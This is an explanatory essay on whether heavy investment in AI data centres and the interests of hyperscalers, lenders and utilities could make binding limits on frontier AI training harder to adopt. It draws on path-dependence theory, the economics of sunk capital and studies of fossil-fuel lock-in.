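# How AI infrastructure investment and industry interests could lock out later limits on frontier AI

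## The AI data-centre buildout and the limits it might obstruct

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses thousands of specialised chips for training AI models and running them for customers. Since about 2023, a handful of American technology companies have been building them rapidly, with help from governments that want the industry in their own countries. The buildout now costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Some researchers and campaigners fear that spending on this scale will make frontier AI hard to restrain later, whatever people learn about its dangers.

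Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training them. A limit is a binding national or international rule that caps, places conditions on or halts that training or the models' deployment. The concern is lock-in, where earlier choices make changing course much more expensive or politically difficult than it would have been at the start. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, uses the term only for past choices that rule out the alternatives altogether. The broader sense suits this question better because a limit could remain possible in principle but be too expensive or politically difficult for any government to adopt.

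### What the companies are building

Most data-centre spending goes on equipment. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% on data centres. The servers hold the chips, and the network connects the chips so that thousands can work on one model. This equipment ages much faster than the buildings.

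Data centres also need a lot of power. Single sites draw from 300 megawatts to more than a gigawatt, and the top of that range matches the output of a nuclear reactor (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Loads this large need new grid infrastructure. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building a 100-mile high-voltage line for $1.2 billion to serve a single 2-gigawatt Meta campus (*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, 2026).

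The main builders are the hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres), chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Frontier model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are among their customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how much depends on these data centres. They are a cloud company's product, probably a model developer's largest cost, and a chip maker's main source of demand. A rule that idled data centres would therefore hurt at least three industries.

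### How fast the spending has grown

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $155 billion on it in 2023, according to Fitzgerald's newsletter Platformonomics. In the third quarter of 2026, they spent over $210 billion. Fitzgerald puts this at 84% of their spending for all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The table shows their capex after 2024 in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from the April edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

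| Company | Spent in 2025 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 140+ (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416.4 | 640+ | 720–740 |

If the October guidance holds, the four will have nearly tripled their annual spending in two years.

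These totals vary somewhat by source. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $359 billion for 2025, well under the $416 billion above. Leases may explain part of such gaps, since Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex trend* adds new finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, to cash purchases. Amazon's total also includes warehouses and robots, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in the third quarter. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that comparisons across incompatible measures can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is. Still, all of the counts show investment rising.

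The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that Wall Street analysts expect more than that from five companies, including Oracle, and have raised their initial 2027 estimates by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The research firm TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion for nine companies, including China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

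None of this investment is certain. Fitzgerald's guess assumes that the industry doesn't start seriously "pacing" itself. Investors could also lose patience. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes how Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, which combined heavy spending with disappointing profits. And the companies are running out of their own cash. ICICI Bank's researchers, cited in NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026), expect capex to take 90% of the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026 and 104% in 2027, up from 45% over 2022–2025, so lenders are also gaining a stake in the buildout.

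### Which limits are in question, and what each would idle

Data centres are used both to train AI models and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. Training a frontier model ties up a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months, while inference brings in most of the revenue. Many of the same chips can do either job, so how much a limit would cost the owners depends largely on whether it covers training alone or inference as well.

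**Caps on training compute.** A cap forbids training runs above a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is probably the fullest proposal. It describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would set FLOP thresholds, stop research that advances towards superintelligence, and keep current, safe applications available. Such a cap would idle clusters built for the next, larger training runs, unless their owners could switch them to other work. Inference, smaller training runs and ordinary cloud computing would earn as before, but the owners would still lose something on the chips used for them, because they bought many of those chips expecting better models to bring more customers. However, a cap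 that bound every competitor would spare the owners the cost of the next round of building.

**Licensing.** Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model above some level of capability. The rule would do little more than delay companies that get a licence. Those that don't would lose the income from their newest model, but could still use their data centres to serve older models or other tenants. The closest recent example is from June 2026, when the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models (Fried, Hudson Institute). Such controls cut off foreign customers, but the hardware can still be used to serve everyone else.

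Under **a negotiated pause**, states would agree to halt all frontier training for a time. This would idle the largest training clusters and weaken the case for sites still under construction, though inference on existing models could continue unless the agreement also covered deployment. Chip owners' losses would depend heavily on how long the pause lasted, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that it is still unclear what conditions should lead to such an agreement being relaxed. Alphabet's servers generally have useful lives of six years, so a six-month halt would be a minor loss, but an open-ended one could use up most of the equipment's value.

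**Verification at data centres.** Governments would track AI chips and check what they are being used for, so that each government could trust the others to keep to a cap or a pause. Verification by itself would leave almost no chips idle, but it would take time and reduce companies' secrecy, since outsiders may need access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to details of how the company trained it. The buildout might make verification slightly easier, because a gigawatt campus is hard to hide.

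If capital at risk drives companies' resistance to limits, they should oppose an open-ended pause most, caps and licences less, and verification least. This prediction can be checked against their conduct.

### The lock-in claim

The claim is easier to examine as a chain of four steps:

1. Companies and governments spend money on assets that they can't easily sell or put to another use.
2. The owners, and others who depend on the assets (lenders, suppliers, utilities, towns with a new tax base), gain a stake in keeping them busy.
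3. These groups organise to protect the stake through lobbying, campaign money and public warnings. Governments may also protect it unasked, for fear of losing the investment.
4. Limits on frontier AI fail, or pass in a weakened form.

Any link in this chain could fail. Owners who can move their chips to inference have less to lose from limits. People with a stake may stay passive or want different things. For example, a utility wants to sell its electricity and cares little about which model is trained with it. An organised industry can lose a vote or accept compensation. Sunk investment can also weaken an owner's position, because a finished data centre can't be moved and the host government can then raise taxes or rewrite the terms. Limits might also fail for reasons unrelated to the buildout, in which case the chain would seem to fit the outcome without explaining it.

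The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has made the fullest version of the argument as it applies to AI, in a chapter on firms that want to be too big to fail. It argues that Microsoft, Google and Meta chose to build ever-larger models, though this was not technically necessary. They now need AI to be profitable, and they seek public money and the rollback of regulation to reduce their risk. The stock market has become tied to their success; seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500 when the institute wrote. In the institute's view, public support for the infrastructure then creates "a path dependency toward continued dominance by large AI firms". A companion chapter, *AI Arms Race 2.0*, adds that talk of a race with China shields the companies from regulation by presenting regulation as harmful to the nation.

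This covers the first three steps fairly well. But the institute is concerned with market dominance and who pays for it, and doesn't discuss international limits on frontier training. Five companies could keep their dominance and also obey a training cap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly treats AI infrastructure as a source of structural power, mainly power over who gets access to computing and who depends on whom.

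In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also expects preventive international limits to fail, but for other reasons. He thinks the United States has little to gain from a treaty because it could regulate its own companies through its own institutions, and that verification would force both great powers to open up technology they guard closely. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters, and they revise their views faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal topic and nearly collapsed once AI became politically important. Leicht doesn't mention sunk capital, and neither do others who are pessimistic about international limits. Chatham House cites weak enforcement and the United Nations' need for consensus. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening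 US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the split between the two leading powers.

One of Leicht's examples counts against lock-in, because it suggests that heavy spending could bring a limit sooner. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended the naval arms race that followed the First World War, and Leicht says this happened because Britain could no longer afford to continue. One possible trigger he lists for an AI agreement is a similar moment, when the race starts to hurt the leading countries.

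A defender of the lock-in claim could reasonably reply that the industry's interests may have helped produce American reluctance. Leicht has since suggested something similar. He told 80,000 Hours that he doubted Americans would accept a strategy in which a fast follower gives away models a few months behind the best American ones, partly because trillion-dollar companies have built their revenue plans on selling exclusive frontier models. Those are future profits, though, and only resistance motivated by money already spent counts as lock-in, even if a company might fight a limit just as hard for money it hopes to make.

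Schneier and Sanders (2026), who are critics of the industry, make the same distinction in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*. They consider the data centres small compared with the companies' real goal, which is to capture the value that entire industries now create. They also think the building boom may prove "a momentary spike", as smaller models move onto people's own devices. If they're right, AI companies' political power would outlast the buildout and depend little on it.

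### What evidence there is

As of October 2026 there seems to be no published study that directly tests the four-step claim on AI. The closest evidence comes from disputes over data-centre construction, and it is mixed. In Saline township, Michigan, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and obtained a settlement that let them build, as Schneier and Sanders recount. Yet opposition has grown along with construction. By August 2026 legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, and New York had become the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). However, all of these rules concern land, water and electricity, so they can block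 a data centre without causing any company to train a smaller model.

The rest of the evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the chain. Theories of how investment shapes later policy predict when lock-in should occur and what would prevent it, but not how strong it will be for AI. Statistical studies of fossil-fuel energy come closest to measuring an effect, because they can compare many countries and regions that have different amounts of coal and oil capital and different climate laws. They are an imperfect guide to AI, because chips can't run for decades as power plants can.

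Company accounts, loan contracts and utility filings show who would lose money under a limit and roughly how much, but not whether they would act against it. Lobbying and election records show organised political activity, but spending money doesn't always gain influence. Some of the AI industry's political spending also cancels out. In a 2026 New York congressional primary, political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety.

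The most direct evidence on the final step is how companies and governments responded when someone proposed a limit. There have been few such cases, and in each it's hard to tell whether capital at risk, hoped-for profit or rivalry with China drove the response. There are more historical cases with known outcomes: arms-control treaties that passed or failed when there was a large weapons industry, regulation after earlier investment busts, and phase-outs in which governments paid the owners to stop. These can show that heavy investment doesn't always defeat a limit. How far they apply to AI depends on whether the owners had as much to lose, and as many other uses for their assets, as data-centre owners have now.

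## Theories of how past investment shapes later policy

Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have studied how past investment shapes later choices, mostly with typewriters, cars and power plants in mind. Some of their theories explain how a technology can become hard to displace even when nobody defends it. Others explain when a technology's owners will defend it, and these matter more for limits on frontier AI.

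### How chance can settle a contest between technologies

The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), in which two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each picks whichever technology offers the greater benefit at that moment and then keeps it. Half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, but nobody can predict the order in which they arrive. Both technologies have increasing returns, which means that each step along a path raises the benefit of continuing on it. Here, each adoption makes a technology more beneficial to the next buyer, because its makers improve it with experience.

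An R buyer gets a_R + r·n_A from technology A and b_R + r·n_B from B. The terms a_R and b_R are what each technology would pay her if nobody had adopted it yet, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is what each earlier adopter adds. She leans towards A, so a_R is larger than b_R. But she'll choose B once its lead outweighs her preference:

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

The same reasoning applies to S buyers, with the technologies swapped. Suppose the payoffs are:

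| | From technology A | From technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 2·n_A | 5 + 2·n_B |
| Type S | 5 + 2·n_A | 10 + 2·n_B |

An R buyer switches to B once B leads by more than (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 adopters, so a lead of three is enough. A lead of three for A also wins over S buyers. There's a one-in-eight chance that the first three buyers are all R, in which case all three take A. If the fourth is an S, she gets 11 from A and 10 from B, so she takes A too, as does everyone after her. If the first three are all S instead, every buyer takes B.

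With a more mixed order of arrivals, the lead shifts back and forth until one side eventually leads by three, after which its lead only grows. Reaching that point takes nine buyers on average in this example. A's chance of winning is 50% at the start, 67% once it leads by one and 83% once it leads by two.

Intervening late is also much more expensive. When the fourth buyer arrives, a subsidy of just over 1 would lead her to choose B. Twenty buyers later, A has 23 adopters and would give an S buyer a payoff of 51, so the subsidy would have to exceed 41. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in.

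The result holds only if returns keep increasing. If they level off, both technologies can survive. If they fall, as with hydroelectric power once builders have used the best dam sites, buyers move back to whichever technology is behind. AI data centres probably have some increasing and some falling returns, since developers learn from each training run but compete for scarce electricity.

More importantly, Arthur's model does not include lobbying. Technology B loses because each new adopter prefers technology A, and a government could still ban A outright. The model is therefore much more useful for studying policies that nudge buyers than for studying binding limits.

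### The objection that harmful lock-ins are rare

Arthur's best-known critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, think that even markets rarely get stuck in avoidable mistakes. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three cases that people often confuse. In the first, a past choice persists but does no harm. In the second, it turns out badly in a way that nobody could have foreseen. In the third, it is a mistake that people could have avoided with what they knew, or could still correct for less than the correction is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common.

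Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint another of Arthur's examples and start their argument from it. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, but B's value rises three times as fast as more people adopt it. The two are equal at 30 adopters, and at 100 B is worth 34 and A is worth 20. The first adopter chooses A, everyone else follows, and they all end up with the worse technology.

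Liebowitz and Margolis see two ways to avoid lock-in to A. Buyers who expect a large market for B can choose it from the beginning, as people bought CD players before most music was on CD. If someone owns B, the owner can also subsidise the first buyers and recover the money later. Arthur thought that foresight could also make lock-in worse. Both views can be right, because buyers will pick whichever technology they expect everyone else to pick, which can be A even if they all know that B is better.

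The historical cases mostly support the critics. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a two-year head start on VHS and still lost, because VHS tapes could hold a whole film or football game. The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survives even though August Dvorak's layout is faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that much of the evidence for the faster layout came from a Navy study that Dvorak himself had supervised.

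However, they limit their conclusion to markets, and concede that a bad arrangement might last a long time where people can't buy their way out of it. This matters for AI because nobody owns a limit on frontier training. If a limit prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, and no company can subsidise the limit now and charge for it later. Lock-in also doesn't have to be inefficient to obstruct a limit, since the buildout could have been a reasonable investment and still have made a later limit harder to pass.

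### Increasing returns in politics

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's ideas to politics. Path dependence broadly means that the order of past events affects which outcomes remain likely. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses the term more narrowly for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes increasingly difficult.

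Increasing returns usually come from four sources. Set-up costs are spread over more units as output grows, people learn with practice, a technology becomes more useful as others coordinate around it, and people commit to a technology they expect to last. All four have political counterparts. A trade association is expensive to set up but fairly cheap to keep running. Its staff learn which officials to call, other groups coordinate their campaigns with it, and politicians who expect it to be around for years try not to offend it.

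Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to self-reinforcing processes because people have to act collectively, formal institutions resist change, and it's often unclear what a policy has caused. People in authority can also use their authority to gain more power. For example, an industry that wins a favourable law can spend the extra income on winning the next one. Arthur's model doesn't include this compounding of power, which the lock-in claim about AI depends on.

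If Pierson is right, a given limit should have been easier to pass in 2023 than in 2026, after three years of heavy building. But public worry about AI can also grow over those years and make limits easier to pass, so comparing the two years would provide only weak evidence for or against his theory.

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy or investment affects the interests and resources of the groups that shape later policy. *Policy feedback and pathways* (Daugbjerg and Kay, 2020) says the field began by explaining how policies reinforce themselves (positive feedback) and more recently turned to how they undermine themselves (negative feedback). *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2010) argues that negative feedback is probably very common, although the literature emphasizes positive feedback. It also questions the usual assumption that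 positive feedback brings stability and negative feedback brings change.

Feedback can undermine a policy in at least three ways, and each could apply to AI:

- Organised groups suffer losses that they didn't expect. Local opposition to data centres over electricity and water is an example.
- Politicians make use of voters' dislike of losses, for instance by campaigning on jobs that AI has replaced.
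- New alternatives make it cheaper to change course. If small models become good enough for most customers, a cap on very large training runs will cost less.

Sometimes there's little feedback. Galvin and Thurston point out in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold, so policymakers can't count on them to create their own defenders. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a related criticism of two scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI. He says the scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The lock-in claim has the same weakness if it covers only the groups that the buildout wins over.

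### Technologies and institutions that grow together

*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) combines the economic and political arguments to explain why industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels when cheaper or cleaner options seemed to exist. Unruh attributes this to a "techno-institutional complex", a large technological system together with the public and private institutions that build, run and regulate it. Cars, for example, need roads, service stations and traffic lights, which companies and public agencies manage. Replacing the petrol engine therefore also requires changes to the infrastructure and institutions around it.

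Unruh offers a narrative and no formal model, so we can't use his paper to estimate how strong the effect is. He also regards lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and his history of electricity includes an early leader who lost. Thomas Edison opened a direct-current system in New York in 1882. When Westinghouse backed alternating current, which could carry power much further, Edison fought it in the courts and in politics, and even persuaded New York State to use it for executions. Alternating current still won the market and eventually absorbed his network, despite his head start and the capital he had already invested. But Edison lost to a rival company with a product to sell, and a limit on AI has no such company behind it.

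AI may be developing its own complex of chip makers, cloud companies, utilities, software firms and the government agencies that buy from them. It's much younger than the one around cars, and a cap on frontier training wouldn't affect most of it. An office that has reorganised its work around a chatbot needs the current model to keep running, but it doesn't need anyone to train a larger one. This dependence therefore protects inference from limits much more than it protects frontier training.

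### Owners on both sides

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, by Colgan, Green and Hale, gives a central role to an organised group that gains from leaving fossil fuels, a group missing from Unruh's account. The paper divides owners by what they hold. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, speed up climate change, while climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value because of it. Policies that protect one kind tend to devalue the other, so the owners fight over policy. Their power grows with the value of what they own, so a long run of victories for one side could leave the other with little influence.

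Colgan and colleagues describe a conflict over climate policy that was one-sided at first. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most of the pressure came from environmentalists. Owners of vulnerable property hardly knew they were at risk, and fossil-fuel companies barely had to exert themselves. Both sides mobilised later, as the threats became concrete. In 2017, investors with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement, and in 2018 associations of Californian crab fishermen sued 30 fossil-fuel companies. Colgan and colleagues expect the conflict to become "existential" where an asset is central to its owner and policy or climate change could wipe it out. They treat the balance of assets as only a first approximation. Norway, for example, is rich in oil but still fairly favourable to climate policy.

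Who would be the equivalent of coastal property owners for AI? There are several candidates, and none fits very well.

**Workers and firms that AI might replace.** A translator can't sell her training, so she can't get out of that investment any more easily than a coal miner can. But current models already threaten her income, so she has more reason to want compensation or restrictions on their use than a cap on the next training run.

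The closest match is probably organisations that a more capable AI could damage, such as banks, hospitals, power grid operators and their insurers, because the danger to them grows as frontier AI advances. However, that danger is uncertain and hard to foresee, and many of these organisations also want to buy better AI.

**Governments that are behind in AI** could see their armed forces and industries lose value if another country pulls far ahead. This gives them a reason to limit the leader, but also a reason to build their own data centres.

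Colgan and colleagues note that owners of climate-forcing assets sometimes back green rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. AI companies could do the same with AI rules, and the spending by Anthropic-linked committees in the New York primary already doesn't fit a division of owners into two camps.

If the danger is as large as some researchers fear, everyone is vulnerable, including the shareholders of the companies that build data centres. This does little to help people organise, because those with a small share in a large common interest tend to leave the work to others, while a few companies with billions at stake do the work themselves. The politics of AI may therefore resemble climate politics around 1990, when campaigners pushed for limits and most owners of threatened assets stayed out of it. A visible AI disaster could change this much faster than rising temperatures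 changed climate politics.

### What an owner stands to lose

An economist might object that rational owners ignore sunk costs. Money that a company can't get back shouldn't affect what it does next, so the hundreds of billions already spent on data centres should be irrelevant to its position on a limit. E-International Relations contrasts this view with historical institutionalism, a school of political science which holds that past investments shape what people want. But the lock-in claim doesn't need owners to be irrational. They aren't defending what they paid. They're defending the quasi-rent, which is what an existing asset will still earn above its running cost and its value in the next-best use:

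quasi-rent = N − V

N is what the asset will earn over the rest of its life, after running costs. V is its value in the best use the limit still allows. The purchase price, K, doesn't appear, so the objection is correct in that sense.

Building also raises the company's stake in avoiding a limit. Before building, the company can still spend the money on something else, so a limit costs it only the profit it hoped for, N − K. After building, a limit costs it N − V. The difference, K − V, is the sunk cost.

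Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a training cluster and expects it to earn $3 billion a year, after running costs, for four years, or $12 billion in total (ignoring interest). One possible limit would ban frontier training but let the cluster earn $2 billion a year by serving existing models. A stricter limit would idle the cluster, and the owner could only sell the equipment for $1 billion.

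| In billions of dollars | Limit on training only | Limit that idles the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the best use still allowed (V) | 8 | 1 |
| Loss if the limit comes before building (N − K) | 2 | 2 |
| Loss if it comes just after building (N − V) | 4 | 11 |
| Increase caused by building (K − V) | 2 | 9 |

Under the training limit, half of the company's loss is profit it would have wanted to protect even if it had not built the cluster. Under the stricter limit, most of the loss exists only because the company has already built it. The company also has less to lose as the cluster ages. After two years, the cluster has only $6 billion left to earn, and the training limit would cost the company $2 billion. Lock-in from chips should therefore fade unless companies keep replacing their equipment.

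The difference between the two columns comes from asset specificity, meaning how much of an asset's value is lost when it moves to another use. Colgan and colleagues describe oil companies as owners with very high exit costs, because drilling equipment and refineries are worth little without fossil fuels. Selling a coal mine doesn't solve the political problem, because the buyer then has the same interest in keeping it open. AI chips are much less specific than refineries if a limit covers only training, and about as specific if it covers inference too. V also depends on what other owners do. If a cap pushes all the frontier clusters into inference at once, prices will fall and each owner will lose more than in the example.

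Liebowitz and Margolis describe the same calculation in ordinary business. A firm will keep an inferior machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. They consider this persistence harmless, and it is harmless to the firm. It becomes a problem only if the machine harms other people and the owner's stake in it helps to block a rule against it.

### Power without lobbying

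An industry may be able to influence policy without lobbying, because governments fear losing its investment. Colgan and colleagues contrast this structural power with instrumental power, which comes from spending on lobbying. They think fossil-fuel companies relied mainly on structural power in the early years of climate politics, when policymakers were reluctant to harm such an important part of the economy. Low spending on lobbying can therefore mean either that an industry is weak or that it has enough structural power not to need lobbying.

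Structural power could obstruct national and international limits for different reasons. Governments can fear that a limit will damage existing assets, causing share prices to fall and loans to go unpaid, or that companies will build their next data centre elsewhere. The threat to build elsewhere should be powerful against a limit in one state or country, but much weaker if all the plausible hosts adopt the same limit. An agreement that includes both the United States and China would largely remove it. The fear of a financial slump would remain, and could grow, because an international limit would affect every large builder at once.

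### How to tell lock-in from other explanations

People could oppose a limit because of money already spent, but also because they hope for profit, want to compete with China or sincerely believe that faster progress in AI will do more good than harm. Opponents with different motives can make the same arguments against a bill, but they would probably react differently if its terms changed.

| What happens | If money already spent drives opposition | If hoped-for profit does | If rivalry with China does | If belief in the technology does |
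|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit exempts existing data centres | Opposition falls sharply | It changes little | It changes little | It changes little |
| The limit binds China too, with reliable verification | It changes little | It falls somewhat, since no competitor can pull ahead | It falls sharply | It changes little |
| Governments compensate owners for idle equipment | It falls sharply | It falls only if the payment covers lost future profit | It changes little | It changes little |
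| Time passes | It rises with construction and falls as equipment ages | It follows expected revenue | It follows China's apparent progress | It stays fairly steady and began before the buildout |

Lock-in should also show up among people with no particular opinion about AI or China. A lender whose loan is secured on a data centre has a reason to oppose a limit only if it threatens the loan, for example by idling the data centre. A company that rents all its computing on short contracts should care less about idle chips than the company that owns them, although it may oppose limits just as strongly to protect its future products.

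Companies will often oppose limits both to protect their investments and to compete with China. A company with capital at risk has good reason to cite Chinese competition, because policymakers in Washington find that more persuasive than the company's potential losses. Whether companies accept a limit when its terms change is therefore better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give. The best comparison would be between American companies that compete with the same Chinese developers but own very different amounts of specialised equipment. If they oppose the same limit equally hard, capital at risk probably isn't the reason.

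## What studies of fossil-fuel energy measured

No one seems to have made such a comparison of AI companies yet, but researchers have made similar ones of electric utilities, which own very different mixes of coal, gas, nuclear and wind plants and have faced the same climate bills. Others have estimated how much carbon dioxide existing plants will emit before they close, and what it would cost to close them sooner. This later work tried to measure the carbon lock-in that Unruh had only described.

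### Emissions that existing plants have yet to produce

A power plant's committed emissions are the carbon dioxide it will release over the rest of its life if it runs as expected:

committed emissions = capacity × hours of use a year × emissions per unit of electricity × remaining years

*Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Socolow, 2014) applied this to almost 92,000 generators worldwide. In its data, the average recent coal plant runs at 44% of its capacity and emits 1.09 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A 1-gigawatt plant therefore emits about 4.2 million tonnes a year, or almost 170 million over 40 years. Six such plants commit the world to roughly a billion tonnes, or one gigatonne (Gt).

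Estimates of future emissions from existing power plants depend heavily on how long the plants are assumed to last. *Carbon Lock-In*, a review by Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), gives three estimates for the plants that existed in 2012. They would emit another 98 Gt if each lasted 20 years, 307 Gt at 40 years and 578 Gt at 60 years. Halving the assumed life from 40 years to 20 cuts the total by two-thirds, because newer plants run for fewer years and plants already over 20 years old add nothing.

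It's hard to say which lifetime is right. Davis and Socolow chose 40 years for simplicity, although the coal generators in their records had a median age of 32 when they closed. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* (2019) gives a historical average of about 50 years. The gap may be partly because records of closed plants leave out the old ones still running. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* (2023) forecasts a retirement age for each plant instead of using a single figure.

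Davis and Socolow also warn that "committed" doesn't mean inevitable. Owners usually close power plants because running costs, revenue and the price of a replacement no longer justify keeping them, rather than because the equipment fails. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* (2019) uses Davis and Socolow's retirement curves to argue that the equipment existing in 2018 left room to meet the 1.5°C target. Committed emissions therefore measure how much existing equipment would emit if nothing changes, but they are a poor measure of how hard it would be to change.

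A similar calculation for AI would count the computing that existing chips could still do. If Alphabet's six-year server life is typical, that computing would end within about six years after new purchases stopped, while young coal plants could run for decades.

### The cost of retiring equipment early

*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, 2015) combines equipment life with three other measures, and applies them to power plants, vehicles, buildings and factories.

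**Over-committed emissions** are the part of committed emissions that exceeds a climate target. Erickson and his co-authors compared two scenarios from the International Energy Agency, one in which the world carries on as usual and one in which it limits warming to 2°C. They counted the lifetime emissions of equipment that the world would install between 2015 and 2030 in the first scenario but not in the second. If a country would normally build two coal plants a year but only one on the low-carbon path, it over-commits one plant's lifetime emissions each year.

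**The carbon price needed for early retirement** is the price at which scrapping existing equipment and buying a clean replacement costs the same as keeping it. The calculation compares the full cost of the replacement, including construction, with only the running cost of the existing equipment, which is mostly fuel. This favors the existing equipment because its owner has already paid for it.

**Institutional entrenchment** is meant to measure the support that a technology gets from laws, habits and politics. Erickson and his co-authors estimate it by dividing a technology's 2030 market share in the first scenario by its share in the second. Coal has 44% of the power market in the first and 23% in the second, so it scores 1.9.

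Coal plants, gas plants and cars account for most of the 270 Gt that the paper counts as over-committed:

| | Equipment life | Over-committed emissions | Carbon price needed for early retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 45 years | 200 Gt | About $30 a tonne |
| Gas power plants | Decades | 25 Gt | $20 a tonne |
| Petrol and diesel cars | Relatively short | 14 Gt | Over $1,000 a tonne |

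Seto and colleagues cite the same research for a coal price of "up to $100", but Erickson gives $30 as the average. All these prices depend on forecasts of fuel and technology costs that are more than a decade old.

The result for cars is surprising because cars wear out much sooner than power plants. But equipment with a short life can still be expensive to displace. If replacing a working car with an electric one cost $3,000 a year more than keeping it, and saved three tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the carbon price would have to reach $1,000 a tonne for the replacement to pay for itself. A coal plant is expensive to replace too, but it emits so much that the cost per tonne saved is small.

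Waiting does cost less when equipment has a short life. Erickson and his co-authors note that buying an efficient car in the first place would cost much less than scrapping an inefficient one early. A government can require new cars to be electric and let the old ones wear out.

Cars also show that a technology can persist even though each machine is short-lived. For a century, people kept replacing old petrol cars with new ones. AI companies could likewise keep replacing old chips with new ones.

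The fourth measure is the weakest, but it matters most for the politics of AI. It uses market share, on the assumption that a technology with a larger share has more political support. Erickson and his co-authors say that campaign contributions or jobs might measure political lock-in better, but they needed something simple enough to use worldwide. Their results therefore can't show whether owners use their power to keep a technology in place.

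### Lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied owners' influence directly in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). They examined the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse-gas emissions and let companies trade a fixed number of permits. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate.

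Meng and Rode needed to know what each company stood to gain or lose from the bill without relying on the companies' own statements. They compared a betting market on the bill's chances with the share prices of companies that lobbied (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). If a company's shares fall 1% whenever the bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points, investors expect the bill to cost the company about 10% of its value.

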